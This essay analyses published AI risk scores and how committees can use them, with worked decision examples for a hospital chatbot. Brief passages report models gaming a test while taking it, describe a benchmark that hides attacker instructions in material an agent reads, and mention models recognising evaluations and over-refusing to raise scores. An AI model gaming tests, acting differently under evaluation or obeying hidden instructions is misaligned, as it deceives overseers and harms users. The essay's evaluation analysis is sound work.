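A new set of weights can reverse a ranking overnight. In RiskRubric's second version, the weight on security falls from 25% to 20%, and a pillar called Excessive Agency, which covers whether a system stays within its permitted scope, replaces Reputation. Here is how two invented models would fare if the total is a weighted average:

| Pillar | Old weight | New weight | Model A | Model B |
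|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 15% | 16% | 60 | 90 |
| Reliability | 20% | 16% | 90 | 75 |
| Security | 25% | 20% | 90 | 75 |
| Privacy | 20% | 16% | 90 | 80 |
| Safety | 15% | 16% | 70 | 90 |
| Reputation | 5% | 0% | 90 | 80 |
| Excessive Agency | 0% | 16% | 80 | 80 |
| **Old total** | | | **82.5** | **80.8** |
| **New total** | | | **80.4** | **81.4** |

B now leads instead of A, though neither model has changed and they tie on the new pillar. The new weights may well be better, since Catteddu reasonably argues that Reputation mixed up a vendor's record with a model's behaviour. But a security team that had approved A for scoring above 82 would see the score fall below that mark and might look for a fault in the model.

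F5's monthly scores may include a misleading comparison. In an edition after May 2026, F5 reported that three versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 had lost between 11 and 18 points, with one falling from 91.03 to 73.31. F5 describes the models as losing ground, but anyone can download these open-weight models, and a downloaded copy doesn't change. The drop more likely came from a change in F5's attacks, its scoring or the way it ran the models than from a decline in the models themselves.

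FAR.AI's cost estimate has a subtler version of the problem because it includes the developer's price per query. If Google halved its prices, the estimated cost of breaking Gemini would fall from $278 to roughly $139, which would matter to an attacker on a budget even though Google's safeguards hadn't changed. Timm and colleagues report that other ways of estimating cost change the amounts but not the order of the models.

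Letter grades also add jumps at their cutoffs. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the AI Safety Index. Its latest score was 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. That was still higher than the 2.10 it received a year earlier in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025).

### Tuning to the measure

Once a score affects sales or reputation, developers have a reason to improve the score itself. The best-documented example comes from Chatbot Arena, which measures popularity rather than risk by having people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbots' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions there before releasing Llama 4, under rules that let a developer choose which results to publish. Even if all 27 had been equally good, the highest score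 would on average have been about two standard errors too high.

Singh and colleagues also trained a model on different amounts of Arena data. With the largest amount, its win rate on a test of similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis, but the experiment shows how much a developer can gain by training on prompts like the leaderboard's.

In safety testing, developers can block the exact prompts that circulate publicly. Scores on a leaderboard that reused those prompts could rise steadily while slightly altered attacks kept working. To account for such blocking, Timm and colleagues write new versions of known attacks, and FAR.AI also withholds some attacks.

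Another easy way to improve a model's risk score is to make it refuse more requests. Scale Labs publishes two numbers for each model, one for potentially harmful content and one for refusals of harmless prompts, so readers can see when this happens. Some models do well on the first number because they are overly cautious.

Companies can also make changes aimed at raising their grades. The Future of Life Institute suggests ways for each company to raise its future scores with "relatively modest effort", such as publishing a safety framework or a whistleblower policy. These steps are sensible, but writing a policy is much easier than following it. The institute warns that published frameworks often have "weak teeth", with no measurable thresholds or independent audits.

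Models may also game a test without their developers intending it. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports a July 2026 UK AI Security Institute finding about five leading models. Keeping prompts and data private offers little protection against this, because the gaming happens while the model is taking the test.

Tuning a system to a score does no harm if the score measures the actual goal. For example, FAR.AI wants developers to block every attack in its published standard, since real attackers could use the same ones. Tuning becomes a problem when a developer can raise the score without making the system safer.

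### What public grades have achieved

Restaurant hygiene grades are the classic evidence that public grades work. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display letter grades in 1998. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared the county with the rest of California and found that inspection scores rose and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%.

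In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that the 20% fall didn't hold up when they added more hospital records and data on illnesses that doctors must report. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before the grades appeared, so admissions would have dropped afterwards anyway. Other counties in the region showed the same apparent benefit, although they hadn't changed their grading.

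That comparison is hard to reconcile with the original conclusion. It removes the main evidence that hygiene grades made people healthier, though a small effect could still be lost among outbreaks and gaps in reporting. Higher inspection scores alone can't replace that evidence, because restaurants may have become better at passing inspections without becoming cleaner.

The evidence on AI grades is weaker still. Six of the seven companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in both summer 2025 and summer 2026 improved their scores, while xAI's fell from 1.23 to 0.65 on a scale where an A is 4. The average for all seven rose from 1.40 to 1.47. Over roughly the same period, according to the reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if they approached certain dangers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities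 grow* (2026) treats this as a sign that voluntary safety commitments are eroding before governments have replaced them with anything durable.

None of this shows what the companies would have done without the index, and they might have retreated further. Legal deadlines could also explain the improvements, since several companies published fuller safety frameworks as deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. An average change of 0.07 is small enough that different indicators or stricter reviewers could account for it.

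Some companies seem to feel little pressure from their grades. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* says that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which hold the last four places, didn't answer the institute's survey. Not answering may reflect poor safety practices, but it also leaves the reviewers with less evidence of good ones. Mistral, in last place, responded that the framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models, which it releases for others to download and modify. A grade puts less pressure on a company that can convince its customers the framework doesn't apply to it.

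### When a single score is defensible

A single score is easiest to defend when it rates the thing that someone is choosing. The AI Safety Index rates companies, so it is little help in choosing between two chatbots, but it may be relevant if a hospital is deciding which supplier to depend on for the next ten years.

The score should also combine only results that the buyer is willing to trade off against each other. Anything the buyer won't trade off belongs in a fixed requirement, as in Credo AI's scheme. The order of the candidates should stay the same under any weights the committee finds reasonable. Otherwise, the committee should debate the weights before it looks at the ranking.

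A difference between two scores is meaningful only if it is larger than the likely error. FAR.AI's gap between $58 and more than $14,000 is easily large enough. The AI Safety Index gives Z.ai 0.88 and Alibaba 0.87, which is a tie in practice.

The publisher should state its scoring rule and number each version. When the rule changes, it should score the same systems under both versions so that readers can tell whether a score changed because of the new formula or a new fault in the system. It also needs to test with prompts that developers haven't seen, and to measure separately whatever developers could most easily sacrifice to improve their score, as Scale Labs does for refusals.

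FAR.AI's leaderboard meets most of these conditions for the narrow question of how hard it is to break four models with one family of attacks. RiskRubric could help the hospital cut 40 models down to five, especially if the committee sets minimum scores for individual pillars. Reavis similarly recommends monitoring a model more closely if it scores low on transparency and checking its input more strictly if it is vulnerable to malicious prompts. This advice uses the pillar scores, not the overall letter grade.

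## What do decision-makers need besides the score?

Suppose the hospital's committee has used published grades to narrow its list to one chatbot. It now has to decide whether to pay for a safeguard, such as a pharmacist who checks every answer about medicines. The committee can't decide this from the grade alone, because the decision also depends on what the pharmacist costs, how large a loss the checks would prevent and how likely that loss is.

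### The threshold for action

Let C be the yearly cost of the safeguard, L the loss it would prevent, and p the probability of that loss in a year without it. Paying for the safeguard costs C. Doing without it costs p × L on average. The safeguard is therefore worth buying when

p > C / L

If the pharmacist costs $20,000 (C) and a serious dosing error would cost the hospital $1 million (L), the pharmacist is worth the cost when the probability of such an error (p) is above C / L, or 2%. If a safeguard prevents only a share *e* of such losses, the threshold rises to C / (e × L), so a pharmacist who catches half the dangerous answers is worth $20,000 only if p is above 4%.

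Two hospitals with the same chatbot, similar patients and the same 1.6% probability of a loss can rightly make different choices about buying a pharmacist's checks. One would have to hire an outside pharmacist for $20,000, so the checks are worth buying only if the probability of a loss is above 2%, and it does without them. The other has a pharmacist with spare hours who would cost it $10,000, so its threshold is 1% and it buys the checks.

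Applying the rule requires a probability, which a grade of "Good" or an index score of 67 doesn't provide. Someone has to estimate it from the failure rate, the number of relevant questions and the chance that a patient acts on a bad answer. The estimate can be rough, as long as it shows which side of the threshold the hospital is on.

### What a range adds

The 1.6% could be an average of very different possibilities. Suppose the committee's advisers think there are four chances in five that the true probability is 0.5%, and one chance in five that it is 6%. Which figure is right depends on whether the chatbot recognises dangerous drug combinations when patients use brand names, and nobody has tested this.

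The average is 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 6%, or 1.6%. With a threshold of 2%, the committee should do without the pharmacist and accept an expected loss of $16,000. If it could learn the true probability first, it would hire the pharmacist only in the bad case:

expected cost = 0.8 × $5,000 + 0.2 × $20,000 = $8,000

A test that reveals the true value is therefore worth up to $8,000. The hospital with the cheaper pharmacist would already pay $10,000 for the checks, and the test could show that they aren't needed. With the test, that hospital's expected cost would fall to $6,000, so it should pay at most $4,000 for it.

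If the advisers had instead been sure that the probability was between 1.4% and 1.8%, the average could still be 1.6%, but no test result within that range would change either hospital's choice, so the test would be worth nothing to them. A committee that sees only "1.6%" can't tell which situation it is in.

Real tests also make mistakes. Suppose the test gives the right answer with probability *a*, whichever value is true. A correct warning saves the first hospital $40,000, the difference between an expected loss of $60,000 and the pharmacist's cost. A false alarm wastes $15,000, because the hospital pays $20,000 to avoid an expected loss of $5,000. For tests good enough to act on,

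value of the test = 0.2 × a × $40,000 − 0.8 × (1 − a) × $15,000

| How often the test is right | Most the first hospital should pay |
|---|---|
| 100% | $8,000 |
| 90% | $6,000 |
| 70% | $2,000 |
| 60% | $0 |

A test that is right 60% of the time tells the committee something, but too little to justify hiring the pharmacist based on its warning. The committee also needs to know how long the result stays valid. If the chatbot stayed the same for five years, the hospital could use one result for five yearly decisions, but that period is much shorter if the vendor replaces the underlying model every few months.

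### Losses and decisions that nobody can reverse

The threshold treats a 1.6% chance of losing $1 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $16,000. That is reasonable for a large hospital group that can absorb the $1 million loss. A small clinic might have to close, in which case L should include the cost of closing. If that brings L to $3 million, the threshold falls to about 0.7% and the clinic should buy the safeguard.

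Some losses, such as a patient's death, have no agreed price. A committee may be unwilling to set one, or may not want its decision to depend on one. It can instead set a fixed limit on the probability of the loss. This makes the committee state how much risk it will accept before it sees the price of the safeguard. There is still a trade-off, because meeting a lower limit costs money that could prevent deaths elsewhere.

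A decision can be irreversible too, and this affects when a test is useful. Suppose the hospital launches without the pharmacist, learns the true probability after three months of monitoring, and hires the pharmacist for the other nine months if the news is bad. If the risk and the cost are spread evenly over the year, the expected cost is

0.8 × $5,000 + 0.2 × (¼ × $60,000 + ¾ × $20,000) = $10,000

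Learning late is therefore worth $6,000, not much less than the $8,000 for learning beforehand. A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download doesn't have this option. If monitoring reveals a danger after three months, the developer can't add a safeguard to copies people already have. Because the information helps only before the release, this developer has a stronger reason to wait for the test.

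### Equal scores with different causes

Two systems with the same grade may also need different safeguards. Google and Alibaba both get a C for their worst-case scores in the Systemic Risk Index, with 50.9 and 48.3 points. Emmerson and colleagues also ran InjecAgent, a benchmark that gives a model a routine task and hides an attacker's instruction in the material it has to read. Google scores 92.5 on it and Alibaba 63.0. Alibaba does better in a test where the model plays a persuader with an unethical goal, scoring 52.5 to Google's 37.9.

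The InjecAgent result doesn't count towards the grade because the researchers decided that it doesn't reflect the cyberattack risk that the category covers. It could still matter a great deal to the hospital if patients can upload letters for the chatbot to read, because a hidden instruction might then reach a system that can open medical records. The committee could limit what the chatbot can do after reading an upload, but it would have no reason to consider this if it saw only two C grades.

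A useful report includes the kind of failure that produced the score, the conditions under which it occurred, and any relevant results the score leaves out. The hospital still has to test its own configuration, because the index combines results for a company's models and the hospital would use only one.

### What users of a risk score understand

Emmerson and colleagues designed their dashboard to make this sort of detail easy to find. They asked 21 volunteers to explore it freely and then rate 13 statements on a five-point scale. These are the numbers who chose one of the top two ratings:

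| What volunteers said they understood or could do | Out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Understand what the score represents | 20 |
| Tell whether it shows the average or the worst case | 17 |
| Easily find a score's sources, methods and limitations | 15 |
| Understand how capability weights are determined | 14 |
| Distinguish missing measurements from poor performance | 12 |
| Understand what the score does *not* represent | 10 |

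Only 12 agreed the dashboard made clear that one overall score isn't enough to call an organisation safe. This is a little discouraging, because the dashboard exists largely to keep people from judging safety by a single score, and its users had just spent time exploring it. Someone who sees the grade in a news article would have even less information.

With only 21 volunteers, 10 positive answers could mean that anywhere from about 28% to 68% of similar users would answer positively. The answers are also self-reported, so someone who wrongly believes that a B+ certifies a model as safe might still report understanding the score. A better study would ask questions with right answers, such as whether a B+ model could still fail most of the prompts in one category, and then give people a purchasing decision to make.

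### Does it help to state the uncertainty?

There seem to be no experiments of that kind with AI risk scores, but psychologists have run them with weather forecasts, where the decision has the same structure as the hospital's. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, studied it with a game about icy roads, and LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes three such experiments in detail.

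Students played the manager of a road maintenance company for 120 simulated winter days. Each day they saw a temperature forecast and chose whether to spend $1,000 of their virtual budget on salt. If they didn't and the temperature fell to freezing, they lost $6,000. The threshold for salting was therefore a 1/6, or about 17%, chance of freezing. They learned the actual temperature after every decision and could earn a few real dollars by playing well.

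In the first experiment, one group saw only the forecast temperature. Another also received advice on whether to salt, which a program calculated from the correct threshold. Two other groups saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a number of "days like this" out of 100. The results below are for the 150 students who played with the more accurate forecasts first. The shortfall is how much worse their decisions were, on average, than the best possible ones. The last two columns cover days with a chance of freezing fairly close to the threshold.

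| Information added to the temperature | Shortfall per day | Trust (1 to 5) | Salted when it wasn't worth it | Didn't salt when it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $330 | 2.14 | 30% | 51% |
| Advice | $293 | 2.21 | 22% | 51% |
| Chance as a percentage | $223 | 2.58 | 10% | 65% |
| Chance as days out of 100 | $205 | 2.82 | 21% | 54% |

Students who saw the chance of freezing made better decisions overall and trusted the forecasts more. Advice alone made no significant difference to either. But among the 134 students who began with the less accurate forecasts, the four groups did about equally well, and their trust didn't fully recover when the forecasts improved. If a risk score is badly wrong the first time a hospital uses it, adding an error band later may not be enough to restore the hospital's trust.

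The last column of the table is the most worrying for anyone who reports rare but serious risks. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, salting was worth the money, yet students who saw the percentage skipped it more often than those who saw only the temperature. A 20% chance probably seemed too small to act on. Of the 155 students who saw a chance in either form, only two described weighing the cost of salt against the penalty. The students who reported a personal cut-off put it at 27% to 31% on average, well above 17%. A committee that reads "3% a year" could make the same mistake if nobody tells it that action is worthwhile above 2%.

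In the second experiment, LeClerc explained the threshold to some students, who read how the program compared $1,000 with $6,000 and arrived at 17%. Their decisions were no better on average than those of students who got unexplained advice or no advice. However, the students who read the explanation never saw the chance of freezing on a given day, so they couldn't apply the threshold themselves and could only trust the program or ignore it.

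In the third experiment, students who saw both the advice and the probability of freezing made clearly better decisions than students who saw only the temperature. LeClerc concludes that the combination works best, but no group saw the probability without the advice, so the experiment can't show how much the advice contributed. *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2011), an earlier summary of the work, reports that adding advice brought no improvement over the uncertainty information alone. The evidence for giving people the probability is therefore stronger than the evidence for adding advice.

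These students had advantages that a hospital committee lacks. They got feedback after every decision, and the probabilities they used were reliable, in that it froze about as often as the forecasts implied. An AI risk estimate may be badly wrong, and the committee might not find out for years. So although the experiments suggest that non-experts can use good probabilities, they don't show that a bad risk estimate would help the committee.

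Publishers of scores may also worry that admitting uncertainty makes them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments that tested this with 4,249 people. Some participants read a plain figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the United Kingdom. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

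Across the four experiments, a numerical range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, and hardly changed trust in the source. The verbal statement lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21. In another experiment, with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website, a range around the unemployment rate made the figure seem slightly less certain but had no significant effect on trust in the figure or the statisticians.

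This is good evidence for printing "4%, with a range of 2.5% to 5.7%" instead of "about 4%, but this is uncertain". Adding only the word "estimated" did no harm, but readers didn't notice any uncertainty either. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range, readers' sense of how uncertain the number was didn't change significantly. Readers may not work out for themselves whether a range is wide enough to matter, so a risk report should also include whether it crosses the threshold.

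The results might not fully apply to AI vendors, because a vendor benefits if its product looks safe, while official statisticians have little to gain from a higher or lower unemployment figure. Trust also isn't always the right goal, since readers should trust a score less after learning that the evidence behind it is poor.

### Separate verdicts in system cards

Some AI developers already report risks separately, mainly in system cards. A developer publishes a system card when it releases a model, describing the model's tests and its own conclusions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and severe misalignment, meaning that the model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. It doesn't give a total score for these risks.

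The September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different levels of safeguards, shows why decision-makers need separate findings for different risks. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, but finds that the model has the strongest cyber capabilities of any it has released. A company may worry about the model acting against its instructions, while a security agency may worry about what criminals could do with it. An average of the two findings would not help these decision-makers, because the company needs the first and the agency needs the second.

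Anthropic changed its verdict on misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. It doesn't claim to have measured a higher risk. The change is sensible, since the possibility of a worse case raises the expected harm. But "low" now expresses both how large Anthropic thinks the risk is and how sure it is. Stating the two separately would show readers whether more testing could restore the old verdict or whether that would require a safer model.

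Words like "low" also have no stated probability, so a reader can't compare them with a threshold of 2% or one in a million. Anthropic may have good reasons not to give a number for an event that has never happened, but it could describe what evidence would raise or lower its verdict by a level. That would give readers more information than the label does.

Some verdicts depend on earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 partly relies on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model that the company had rated as very low in alignment risk. A buyer who read only that card wouldn't know that Anthropic has since become less confident about this kind of risk. In such cases, the publisher should update both verdicts.

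An outside critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that the card's behavioural tests don't support its "very low" verdict without assumptions that the card doesn't justify, though it doesn't conclude that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. It questions whether the tests measure what they are supposed to, and points out that the model may recognise when it is being tested. Very similar models also judged the results, so they may share its blind spots. Dividing a score into separate verdicts doesn't solve these problems, but it made the criticism possible by letting the critic compare one verdict with the tests behind it.

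European law also gives reason to report findings separately. Article 55 of the AI Act requires evaluations of the most capable models to include adversarial testing. The accompanying code of practice treats manipulation and weapons as separate risks, and a good result on one doesn't mitigate the other. Emmerson and colleagues warn that their index, which follows the code's categories, doesn't measure legal compliance. They also accept that experts may reasonably disagree about which benchmarks belong under each risk.

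The hospital could not learn from any of these verdicts whether a chatbot gives the right dose of a blood thinner. System cards are most useful to the hospital for catastrophic risks that it cannot test. For ordinary medical mistakes, it needs evidence from its own setting.

### How much evidence to disclose

Publishing all prompts, responses and marks would open every finding to inspection and make errors easier to find, but it would also give developers the test questions. Suppose a chatbot fails 10% of 1,000 prompts, and the tester publishes 200 of them. If the developer blocks the failures among those 200 and changes nothing else, the measured failure rate falls to 8%. Publishing all 1,000 could bring it down to zero without helping patients who word their questions differently.

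McGregor and colleagues argue that this conflict is limited mainly to longevity. Researchers and buyers both want benchmarks that are correct, consistent, comprehensive and easy to understand. But researchers need to share test items to compare methods and find out where a model goes wrong, while buyers need results that remain valid. A tester can ease the conflict by publishing some prompts, retiring them from the test and writing replacements. The tester can then compare results on the old and new prompts to see whether developers have tuned their systems to the published ones.

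Emmerson and colleagues released their code, data and results. Developers can eventually train on the index's rewritten prompts as well as the original ones, but the public code can be used to generate new rewrites. It is unclear whether these would be different enough to expose a developer who had trained on the old ones.

Evidence may also be kept secret because it contains hazardous detail. A transcript in which a model explains how to make a nerve agent is strong evidence that its safeguards failed, but publishing it would spread the instructions. Emmerson and colleagues leave harmful responses out of their public dashboard for this reason. In its first risk report under the current version of its safety policy, Anthropic considers both its models' capabilities and its safeguards when assessing several catastrophic risks. An entire appendix is redacted in the public copy.

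A redaction may be justified, but an outsider can't tell whether the missing pages contain dangerous instructions or merely embarrassing results. Tiers of access can help with this. A reasonable division would be:

| Who has access | What they can see |
|---|---|
| Anyone | Methods, results for each risk with ranges, known gaps, retired prompts, and the reason for each redaction |
| Buyers under a confidentiality agreement | Results for their intended use, failed conversations without hazardous detail, and the exact configuration tested |
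| Independent evaluators and regulators | Current prompts, full transcripts, the judge's error rates and redacted sections |

The last group should be able to report publicly whether the withheld material supports the published verdict. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, ran external tests for the September system card, where Anthropic describes the findings as consistent with one of its own assessments. That is more reassuring than the company's word alone, and it would be more reassuring still if readers knew what METR could see, how long it had, and whether it was free to publish a disagreement.

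Tiers have drawbacks. A small hospital may lack the staff to read confidential transcripts or the bargaining power to demand them. Evaluators who depend on a developer for access may hesitate to criticise it. The tiers should also reflect how dangerous the material would actually be to release. A conversation in which a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a common medicine would not help a terrorist, so once patients' details are removed, a vendor has little reason to withhold it except to protect the test or its own reputation.

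### The minimum contents of a usable report

McGregor and colleagues define a reliable benchmark as one that can inform real decisions in a stated setting for a specified time. A report on a risk score should meet a similar standard, and it can be short. For the hospital's decision about the pharmacist, one page might be enough:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision and threshold | Pay $20,000 a year for pharmacist checks? Worth it if the yearly probability of a $1 million loss is above 2% |
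| System and setting | Model version, hospital's instructions, filters, permitted tools, type of patient and test date |
| Estimate and range | 1.6% a year; probably 0.5%, but possibly 6% |
| Position relative to the threshold | Average below it, upper value above it |
| Separate findings | Failure rates for dosing, emergencies, privacy and hidden instructions, with any failed requirement listed first |
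| Main cause of the risk | May miss dangerous combinations when patients use brand names |
| What the tests left out | Children, languages other than English, and conversations over several days |
| Source of the judgements | Two pharmacists estimated how often patients would act on a wrong answer; the vendor paid for the benchmark |
| Most useful next test | 200 conversations with brand names; worth up to $8,000 if conclusive |
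| Expiry | Six months, or any change to the model, instructions or tools |
| Access to evidence | Failed conversations available to the committee; current prompts withheld to protect the test |

The report can still include an overall grade, preferably after the threshold and the range. A vendor that can't fill in a row should write "unknown" instead of leaving the row out. In the Systemic Risk Index survey, only 12 of the 21 volunteers said they could distinguish a missing measurement from a bad result. Readers of a hospital report could just as easily mistake a missing measurement for a good result.

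## How should scores be used to rank mitigation work?

Once the hospital's chatbot is in use, staff and testers will probably find more faults than anyone has time to fix. To decide what to fix first, the team needs to know how large each risk is, how much of it a fix would remove, and what the fix would cost. Faults are commonly ranked by risk score, which covers only the first of these.

Suppose the hospital expects to lose $100,000 a year from wrong doses (risk A) and $40,000 a year from leaked patient records (risk B). For $10,000, the vendor can either improve the dosing answers, which would remove 10% of A, or add an identity check before the chatbot opens a record, which would remove 75% of B. A team that starts with the largest risk saves $10,000 a year. The identity check saves $30,000, three times as much for the same money. The useful quantity is

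risk reduction per cost = (expected loss before − expected loss after) / cost of the fix

which is 1 for the dosing answers and 3 for the identity check. The 75% doesn't have to be accurate, because the identity check is the better choice as long as it removes more than 25% of B.

This calculation needs quantities with units, such as expected dollars lost, because removing 10% of an AIVSS score of 9.9 has no defined meaning. Comparing AIVSS scores before and after a fix doesn't help either, because strong mitigation multiplies every score by 0.67. The higher score therefore always drops more (9.9 falls to 6.6, and 7.1 to 4.7), however much harm each fix prevents.

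Fixing the highest-scoring risk first works well when all the fixes need similar resources and remove about the same share of their risks. This is often roughly true of software patches, since a good patch removes the flaw entirely. It is less true of AI models, where retraining or a filter may stop most instances of one failure and hardly any of another.

### Fixes that overlap or make the system less useful

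A fix can reduce several risks at once. Suppose the hospital also expects to lose $30,000 a year from bookings that the chatbot wrongly changes, and that narrowing the chatbot's permissions would halve the losses from leaked records and remove 60% of the losses from changed bookings. Each fix costs $10,000:

| Fix | Saved on wrong doses | Saved on leaked records | Saved on changed bookings | Total saved a year |
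|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better dosing answers | $10,000 | $0 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Identity check for records | $0 | $30,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| Narrower permissions | $0 | $20,000 | $18,000 | $38,000 |

Narrower permissions rank first, even though the identity check reduces the risk of leaked records more and neither of the two risks that narrower permissions reduce is the largest. A team that chose the best fix for each risk separately might never consider narrower permissions.

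The savings in the last column don't simply add up. Narrower permissions halve the losses from leaked records to $20,000, so adding the identity check saves only 75% of that, or $15,000. Together the two fixes save $53,000, not the $68,000 sum of their separate savings. McGregor and colleagues combine precautions the same way in BenchRisk.

The rule assumes that the fixes work independently. If the identity check would also have stopped every leak that the narrower permissions stop, the check adds only $10,000. If the leaks they stop overlap as little as possible, it adds $20,000. The team should therefore recalculate the list after each fix and check whether the next fix stops the same failures as the last.

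Some fixes are worth little alone. For example, an alarm for dangerous answers prevents no harm unless someone, such as a nurse on call, responds to it, and the nurse needs the alarm to know when to respond. It makes more sense to estimate the benefit of the two together, as one fix.

A fixed budget can also change the order. Say the hospital has $20,000 left. One fix costs $12,000 and saves $36,000, or $3 per dollar spent. Two others cost $10,000 each and save $25,000 each, or $2.50 per dollar. The first fix has the best ratio, but buying it leaves $8,000, which is too little for either of the others. Buying the other two saves $50,000 instead of $36,000. With only a few fixes, the team can compare all the affordable combinations.

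Fixes that make the chatbot less useful need another term:

net benefit = expected loss removed − value of lost use − cost of the fix

Refusing all questions about medicines might remove 90% of the losses from wrong doses, or $90,000 a year. If staff had to answer those questions by phone for $70,000 a year, the benefit would be $20,000 before the cost of the fix itself. The risk may also move elsewhere. If half the patients turned to a general-purpose chatbot that was wrong just as often, the hospital's own losses would fall by $90,000, but the harm to patients would fall only about half as much.

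### Risk matrices

Many organisations rank risks with a matrix, a table that combines a likelihood rating with a severity rating. The matrix from HSC Business Services Organisation (2026), which serves Northern Ireland's health system, rates each from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. A rare catastrophe (1 × 5) and an almost certain but negligible event (5 × 1) both score 5 and are graded "Moderate". A hospital that used this matrix would give the same priority to a chatbot that might one day kill a patient and one that makes a harmless spelling mistake every day.

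Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. It can give very different risks the same rating and rate the smaller of two risks higher.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox of two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, so the larger single spill makes the weekly leak "High" and the hourly one "Medium". But the hourly leak spills more than 52 pounds a week, five times as much as the other.

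The errors are worst when severe events are rare and mild ones are common. Suppose likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, both scales are split into low and high at 0.5, and every hazard satisfies

likelihood = 0.75 − severity

A hazard with a severity of 0.6 has a likelihood of 0.15 and a risk of 0.09. The matrix rates it medium because one of its two ratings is high. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 has a likelihood of 0.35 and a higher risk, 0.14, but the matrix rates it low because both of its ratings are low. Every medium hazard in this example carries less risk than every low one, so a team would do better choosing at random than following the matrix.

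AI faults may often be either common but minor or rare but severe, because developers try to fix anything both common and severe before release.

Better labels can't remove all the errors. As Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains, hazards with equal risk lie on a curve, because likelihood equals risk divided by severity. The cells of a matrix have straight edges, so they can't follow the curve. Cox therefore asks for less:

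- Every risk in the top category is larger than every risk in the bottom one.
- A small increase in likelihood and severity never moves a hazard straight from the bottom category to the top.
- Cells that cover similar amounts of risk get the same label, at least at the two extremes.

These modest conditions require every cell with the lowest likelihood or the lowest severity to be in the bottom category. For a matrix with three rows, three columns and three categories, only one arrangement works, with five cells in the bottom category, three in the middle and one at the top.

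The Northern Irish matrix breaks these conditions by grading a rare catastrophe as moderate, but it isn't clear that the matrix should change. The theorem assumes a severity scale with a fixed top, and the lowest likelihood category extends down to zero. Following the theorem would put a rare fatal error in the same category as a rare spelling mistake, which is unlikely to help a hospital. It would be better to take rare catastrophes out of the matrix and estimate them separately.

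Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's warning on 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions, using mostly Canadian data on how common they were among donors. The more severe infections tended to be much rarer (correlation −0.81). Infections that the matrix rated medium still carried more risk than those it rated low, but the risks rated low differed by a factor of about a thousand.

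Vatanpour and colleagues had to add hypothetical infections to produce a reversal. Two of these, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, were rated medium, while a real virus with a risk of 3 was rated low. The researchers conclude that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them. Their results are milder than Cox's theory might suggest, but the test covers only 12 infections, and they assigned the severity values by their own judgement, in powers of ten.

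Even a matrix without ranking errors wouldn't be enough to choose between fixes. Cox argues that its categories can't be used to allocate resources effectively. The dosing and records example shows one reason, which is that a cell doesn't include what a fix costs or how much risk it removes.

### Risk priority numbers

Engineers often use failure mode and effects analysis, in which they list the ways each part of a system could fail. They rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs, and for how hard it is to detect in time, then multiply the ratings:

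risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

A high detection rating means that people will probably miss the failure. It makes sense to include this rating because a wrong dose that a nurse notices may do no harm. It also helps the team remember that better monitoring can be a fix.

But a mild failure can still outrank a deadly one:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
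|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal dose | 10 | 2 | 4 | 80 |
| Wrong visiting hours | 3 | 7 | 4 | 84 |

The ratings are ordinal, so multiplying them has the same problem as in CORTEX. The scale from 1 to 1,000 also looks finer than it is, since only 120 distinct values are possible and many dissimilar failures get the same score.

The drop in a risk priority number is a poor guide to what a fix achieves. If better monitoring lowers the detection rating from 8 to 4, the number halves, whether or not earlier detection halves the harm. For example, noticing a wrong dose an hour after the patient has swallowed it may not help much. In 2019, the American and German car industry associations replaced the number in their joint handbook with a table of action priorities that gives severity the most weight.

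### Does confidence belong in a weighted sum?

Weighted sums add ratings instead of multiplying them. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, describe an automated red-teaming system in which a language model judges each failure and a formula turns its ratings into a priority:

score = w₁ × severity + w₂ × blast radius + w₃ × reproducibility + w₄ × (5 × confidence)

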